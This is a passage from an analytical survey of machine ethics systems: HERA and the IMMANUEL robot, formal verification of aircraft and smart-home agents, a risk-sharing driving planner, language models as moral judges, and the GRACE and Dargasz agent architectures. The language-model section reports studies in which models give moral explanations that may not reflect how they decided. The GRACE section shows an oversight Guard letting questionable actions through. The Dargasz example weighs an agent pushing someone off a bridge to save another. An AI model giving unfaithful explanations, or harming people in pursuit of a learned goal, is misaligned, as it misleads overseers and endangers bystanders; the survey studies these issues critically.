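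The evidence has large gaps. Most participants answered short hypothetical questions online, and most of the research uses trolley problems and similar dilemmas. No experiment covered here compares all the verdicts of the 2017 framework, or of HERA, with people's judgements about the same cases. Predicting which of two dilemmas people find harder is a much easier test than matching all their judgements.

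### Is agreement the right test?

One argument for matching human judgement is that we have little else to judge moral theories by. Philosophers reject a theory when it gives an absurd answer, and they need intuitions to recognise the absurdity. Another argument is democratic: the people who live with a machine should have some say in how it behaves.

But human judgements also vary for reasons that look morally irrelevant. *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* discusses experiments in which one dilemma changed people's judgement of the next, often in one order but not in the other. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports that people are less willing to sacrifice someone who feels physically closer to them. A programmer who wanted a program to match human judgements perfectly would have to give nearby victims extra weight and make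 the program's verdicts depend on its earlier ones.

We could correct for such factors by ignoring the judgements they distort, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a distortion. Distance may be irrelevant, or we may really owe more to the people in front of us. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, ask whether a clash between utilitarianism and our intuitions shows a problem with the theory or with the intuitions. Counting how many people share an intuition won't answer that question.

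Even if a model's verdicts matched people's judgements perfectly, the match wouldn't show which moral theory people hold. In a symposium with Guy Kahane, the psychologist Paul Conway argues that dilemmas can't establish whether laypeople are utilitarians or deontologists, though they are useful for studying how people reach their judgements (Conway and Kahane, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*). Someone may pull the switch because more people survive, because the death is a side effect, or because they imagine that everyone involved would have agreed to it in advance. *Resource-rational contractualism* proposes that something like this last idea underlies the others, and that rules and calculations are shortcuts for working out what rational bargainers would accept.

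Human judgements can also shift towards a machine's verdicts. In two experiments reported in *Moral decision-making 'on the fly' (2025)*, participants learned new moral rules from feedback on their decisions. Their preferences shifted towards those rules when applying them led to utilitarian choices. If people regularly get moral feedback from a program, their later agreement with it is poor evidence that the program was right.

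Disagreement with human judgement is still a good reason to look for mistakes in a model. Almost anyone would object to the verdict that the doctor must give Alpha rather than no treatment, and tracing its cause would reveal that the no-treatment option is missing an event. Agreement is less reassuring, because a model can reach the common verdict despite a mistake. The 2015 trolley program permits pulling the switch, as most people do, even though it briefly places the train on two tracks at once.

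## Running such models in robots, vehicles and language-model agents

The programs described so far start from facts that somebody typed in. A robot has to obtain those facts itself and then act on its conclusions. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis divides this process into steps. Sensors collect data, software turns the data into statements such as "there is an obstacle", a reasoning program chooses a command, and a control system executes it. For people to trust the system, it also has to explain its choice.

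Each step can add its own errors. Suppose an unmanned aircraft has to make an emergency landing without hurting anyone:

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Cameras scan a field | Trees hide a group of people |
| Filling in the facts | Software records who is in the field | It mistakes the people for sheep |
| Solving | A program compares landing sites | It has a bug or runs out of time |
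| Acting | The controls steer the aircraft to the best site | Wind blows it onto a road |
| Explaining | The aircraft reports that the field was empty | The operator takes this for a fact about the field |

Errors in the facts entered are hard to notice because every later step can still work correctly. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) wrote a small program that describes each action with true-or-false entries, such as "endangers human life" and "deliberate lie". Protecting life has a priority of 100 and truthfulness a priority of 50. The program compares two actions at the highest priority where they differ.

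In one of Drechsler and Plump's examples, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth would endanger a life, while lying would only violate truthfulness, so the program ranks lying higher. But if the software that reads the conversation fails to detect the danger, the entry for endangering life is false, and the program ranks giving the attacker the address above lying. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that their guarantees depend on these entries being correct.

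### A robot that gives reasons

Lindner and colleagues built HERA into a robot called IMMANUEL. Its software stores causal agency models and moral principles. A model checker, a program that tests whether a formula is true in a model, takes one model and one principle and returns a verdict, along with the conditions that the action meets or violates. The robot then picks a matching sentence and movements from a database, using the movements to give the impression that it is thinking. For instance, it can say that lying to Mr Smith would "utilize a bad means".

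IMMANUEL solves dilemmas and explains its answers, but it doesn't work out from its surroundings what the dilemma is. Lindner and colleagues report that talking to it helped some people become aware of their own moral views. The robot doesn't need to perceive or do much for this use.

A complicated principle has many conditions, and reciting all of them would make a poor explanation. Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, developed a method for finding the conditions that matter. In their example, a trolley is about to kill one person, and pulling a lever would make it kill a different person instead. HERA's do-no-harm principle forbids any action that causes something bad. Let p stand for pulling the lever, and d₁ and d₂ for the two deaths. Leaving out two similar clauses about the people surviving, pulling the lever is impermissible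 if

(Bad(d₁) ∧ Causes(p, d₁)) ∨ (Bad(d₂) ∧ Causes(p, d₂)).

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict. Here, the verdict that pulling the lever is impermissible follows from two facts together, that the second person's death is bad and that pulling the lever causes it. A necessary reason is a fact that must be true for the verdict to stand. Both facts are necessary, because pulling the lever would be permissible if either were false. The robot looks for necessary reasons that are also part of a sufficient one, which gives short answers such as "pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes the death of person 2".

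Sometimes there is no such answer. If pulling the lever killed both people, either death alone would be enough to forbid it, so neither would be necessary. The necessary reasons would all be either-or statements, such as "pulling the lever causes the first death or the second". The example of the two factories has the same problem, but with causes instead of reasons.

The method is also slow. The program took several minutes on a desktop computer to explain a verdict on this simple trolley case under the principle of double effect, because it lists every minimal reason and there can be exponentially many.

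A more basic limit is that the robot's explanations describe the model rather than the accident. When someone asks why the bystander may leave the lever alone, the robot answers that refraining does not cause the first person's death. This answer follows from how HERA models refraining, so the robot presents a disputed moral assumption as a fact about the trolley.

Lindner and Möllney raise a different worry, using an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker. If you visit a friend in hospital, "because visiting you causes no harm" is a bad reason to give, even if that is why a principle permits the visit.

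### What formal verification establishes

Formal verification by model checking explores every possible run of a program within a modelled environment, whereas ordinary testing tries only some of the situations the program might face. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, applied model checking to an agent that chooses between plans according to an ethical policy.

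The policy is a list of principles ranked by how serious it is to violate them. To compare two plans, the agent sets aside the principles that both violate and compares the most serious remaining violation in each. The plan with the more serious one is worse, and if they are equally serious, the plan with more violations is worse. In Dennis's example, an aircraft turns left, damaging itself and some airport equipment, because turning right would risk hitting people and continuing would risk hitting a manned aircraft.

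Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe how they checked the emergency landing. The policy ranks harming people as worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. The possible landing sites are a field with power lines, a field with people, an empty road and an empty field. The model checker tried the different combinations of available sites and confirmed that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available.

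This kind of check is good at catching slips. For example, in Lindner and Möllney's paper, the definition of "bad" has its inequality reversed, so a consequence with a positive weight counts as bad. Checking a few obvious requirements would expose the same slip in the program.

But the proof covers only what the agent does "to the best of its beliefs", as Dennis and colleagues put it. The proof would still be valid if the aircraft mistook a crowd for grass and landed on it.

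The proof also doesn't show that the policy is good. In another project, Dennis, Fisher and others verified a robot that follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, even though they consider those laws obviously flawed. They proved that the robot breaks the third law, which tells it to protect itself, only when every alternative would break the first or second.

The landing policy also doesn't record how many people a plan endangers, only which principles it violates, so landing on one person and landing on fifty count as equally bad. The proof doesn't reveal this gap. In Drechsler and Plump's sample policy, non-discrimination is a strict rule, which the program checks first, while protecting life is an ordinary priority. The program would therefore let somebody die rather than use a discriminatory criterion to save them. Drechsler and Plump offer the policy only as an illustration,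 but a proof that the program follows it would still succeed.

One response is to have the people affected approve the policy. Dennis and Fisher think this isn't enough, because of a mistake they made while programming a smart home to evacuate people if a fire broke out at night. They gave having the lights on a weight of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe a weight of +10. Turning on the lights would let people see, so they could leave and be safe. Each line of the model looks harmless, but the house used the principle of double effect, which forbids using something bad as a means to a good end. Having the lights on was slightly bad and was a means to safety, so the house would not evacuate anyone.

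The simplified version in print has another, unacknowledged mistake. Double effect requires the agent to intend something good. The only intended result of the evacuation is that people leave the house, and leaving has no positive weight of its own. If unlisted weights are 0, evacuating people is impermissible even in daylight.

Dennis and Fisher now lean towards assigning the −1 to the lights' electricity use, which is a side effect, instead of to the lights themselves. They also recommend checking specific requirements, such as "the house always attempts an evacuation if there is a fire". That check would have caught both mistakes. It works because everyone already knows the right answer, so it helps much less with real dilemmas.

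### Sharing out risk on the road

A car almost never has to choose between two certain deaths, but it constantly decides how much risk to impose on whom. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, attach weights to these risks. Their program repeatedly generates many possible paths for the car and calculates a risk for each road user on each path:

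risk = probability of a collision × expected harm

A neural network predicts how other road users will move, which gives the probability. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mostly on how abruptly a collision would change someone's velocity. For road user A hitting road user B, with masses m, speeds v and an angle α between their directions, the change is

Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 v(A) v(B) cos α).

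If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist and bicycle weighing 100 kg together, the cyclist's velocity changes by 1,500/1,600, or 94%, of the speed at which they collide, and the car's by 6%. The program converts these changes into probabilities of serious injury using American crash data, with separate formulas for people inside vehicles and people without that protection. It does not use age or sex, as the German rules require, so it does not account for a pedestrian's frailty.

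The program then discards any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, as long as a safer one exists. For instance, the car stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would be too dangerous. Among the remaining paths, it chooses the one with the lowest total cost for risk, delay and discomfort. If every path is too risky, only the cost for risk counts. That cost is

J = w(B) × J(B) + w(E) × J(E) + w(M) × J(M) − w(B) × J(R),

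where each w is a weight that the designers choose, and the terms are:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| J(B) | The average risk to all road users |
| J(E) | The average difference in risk between two road users |
| J(M) | The greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| J(R) | The risk to people who are responsible for it, for example because they broke a traffic rule |

The team tested the algorithm in 2,000 simulated scenarios. According to *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a page from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) in Munich, cyclists faced higher risks from cars with a selfish algorithm than from cars with the ethical one. This shows that the ethical terms affect how the car drives, but not that they distribute risk correctly.

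Some made-up numbers show why that is a separate question. Suppose a car has three possible paths, both w(B) and w(E) are 1, and the other costs are the same for every path:

| Path | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passenger | J(B) | J(E) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.0200 | 0.040 | 0.0600 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.0225 | 0.005 | 0.0275 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.0300 | 0.020 | 0.0500 |

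The car chooses path 2, which has slightly more total risk than path 1 but spreads it more equally. Many people would agree with that choice. But the car also prefers path 3 to path 1, although path 3 endangers the passenger without making the cyclist any safer. Philosophers call this levelling down. With two road users, it can happen whenever w(E) is more than half of w(B).

Averaging the risk causes another problem. If 18 more people are nearby and in no danger, path 1's average risk falls from 0.02 to 0.002, while the penalty for being late stays the same. The car therefore becomes more likely to endanger the cyclist because other people are safe. The limit on acceptable risk prevents only the worst cases.

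The formula for responsibility also seems to contain a mistake. In the 2022 text, J(B) is an average but J(R) is a sum. With four road users, a pedestrian who is 50% responsible adds a quarter of their risk to J(B) and half of it to J(R). Since the formula subtracts J(R), these two terms together reward the car for endangering the pedestrian. Geisslinger and colleagues say the algorithm should never do this without some benefit. Dividing J(R) by the number of road users would fix the mistake.

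### Language models as moral judges

A language model can read a description of a dilemma in ordinary language and give a verdict with reasons, without this preparation or explicit weights. But HERA derives its reasons from the same formula as its verdict, whereas a language model's reasons may have little to do with how it reached its answer.

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) gave a range of language models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car can save only one of two groups. The models reasoned before deciding in one condition, and decided first and then explained in the other. Another language model sorted their reasons into consequentialist ones, such as people's future contributions or saving more lives, and deontological ones, such as treating everyone equally.

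| | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of reasons (−1 is all deontological, +1 all consequentialist) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Share of possible extra lives saved | 79% | 64% |

When the models decided before giving reasons, they saved fewer people but gave more consequentialist reasons, and those reasons were less closely related to how many people they saved. Samway and colleagues suggest that explanations given after a decision may serve to meet the expectation of an explanation rather than to report what led to the decision. That is plausible, but the order also changed the decisions, so some of the difference may come from models giving suitable reasons for different choices.

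In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that training has taught language models to sound morally mature without reasoning that way, which they call "moral ventriloquism". They had 13 models respond to six dilemmas and used language models to classify the answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment, through respect for social rules, to abstract principles. About 86% of the answers belonged to the two highest stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. Each model also stayed at much the same stage in every dilemma. Some models, including Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices that seemed to fit a lower stage.

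The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A person who always argued from universal rights would also score the same in every dilemma. Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, not their choices. In his best-known dilemma, about a man who could steal a drug to save his wife, someone at any stage could argue for or against stealing it. A mismatch between the stage of a reason and the "stage" of a choice is therefore weak evidence of inconsistency. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their numbers may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

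### Language models as translators

A language model could instead translate a text into a formal model, from which a solver would derive the verdict. Drechsler and Plump suggest using a language model to turn policy documents into formal rules. Other software would check the rules for consistency, and experts would approve them. The guarantees would then depend only on the approved rules, not on the language model's confidence.

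They don't measure how often such translations would be wrong, but even a low error rate would matter. If a scene needs 20 true-or-false entries and the translator gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole description is right only 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of the time, though some of the errors wouldn't change the verdict.

The proposed checks would miss many of the remaining errors. A consistency check finds contradictions, but leaving out a patient's allergy doesn't create one. Experts can also miss errors when every line looks reasonable, the problem Dennis and Fisher found with the smart home.

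### GRACE and agents that learn reasons

Language-model agents can also act, for example by sending messages or making phone calls. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, object that most AI agents mix their goals and moral constraints in one opaque process, so nobody can inspect or correct the constraints separately. Their proposed architecture, GRACE, has three parts:

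- The Moral Module uses logic to work out which types of action are permissible.
- The Decision-Making Module contains the original agent, which chooses the most useful action of a permissible type.
- The Guard checks that action and blocks it if it isn't of a permissible type.

A person or committee, called the Moral Advisor, can correct the system afterwards.

The Moral Module uses default rules instead of weights. The rules link facts to types of action, and some take priority over others. This approach follows a logic of reasons by the philosopher John Horty. Jahn and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary AI therapist that starts with two rules. Rule 1 is to protect private information. Rule 2 is to follow the patient's explicit wishes, and it takes priority over rule 1.

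A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. Rule 1 stops the therapist from telling the emergency services where he is, because his location is private, so the therapist does nothing. The Moral Advisor objects that the therapist should have reported the danger. The module then adds rule 3, to report foreseeable harm, and ranks it above rule 1.

Next, the patient sends the same message but asks the therapist not to intervene. Rules 2 and 3 now conflict, and nobody has ranked them. The Moral Module permits either reporting the danger or respecting his wish, so in the hardest case the moral decision falls to the original agent, which GRACE was supposed to constrain. A weighted sum would have settled the conflict, though not necessarily correctly. GRACE at least makes the missing ranking visible, and a designer could have it ask a human at that point.

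The Guard's test is also too permissive as defined, because an action passes if it fits at least one permissible type. Suppose the therapist has to protect the patient's address and also respect his wish not to talk about his family. These duties don't conflict, but a reply that revealed his address without mentioning his family would pass because it fits one of the two types.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a working agent built on similar principles. In a simulation, the agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge, where it can knock people into dangerous water. People also fall in by accident. At first the agent may ignore a drowning person because it has no rule about rescues. A "moral judge" then tells the agent that it had a reason to help, and the agent adds the rule. In initial experiments, the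 agent learned its duties this way and acted on them.

The judge in these experiments was a program with built-in rules, so the experiments show that the agent can learn rules somebody has already written down. People may give less consistent feedback. The agent's morals also depend entirely on the judge's. Dargasz suggests that an agent is arguably reasoning soundly if it has learned to put rescues first and so pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. HERA's principle of double effect would forbid this if the first person drowned.

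### Who chose the test cases?

Almost all the evidence for these systems comes from cases their designers made up. HERA's designers demonstrated its principles on a handful of dilemmas. Dennis and her colleagues' proofs cover every possibility within a scenario, but the researchers designed the scenarios themselves. For GRACE, Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept programs and plan to evaluate the full architecture later, including with human overseers.

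The driving algorithm had the broadest test, with 2,000 simulated scenarios. In February 2023, the Technical University of Munich said the team planned to try the software on real streets in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023). GenEth's designers came closest to an independent check of moral verdicts when they compared the program's answers with those of ethicists, but people had already scored the actions for the program.

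None of these tests shows whether two people who model the same situation would get the same verdict. In both the smart home and the push off the bridge, the verdict depends on how the modeller describes the situation. Researchers could measure this with fairly little effort by giving several modellers the same written cases and counting how often their programs give different verdicts. Including a language model among the modellers would also show how well it translates written cases into programs.
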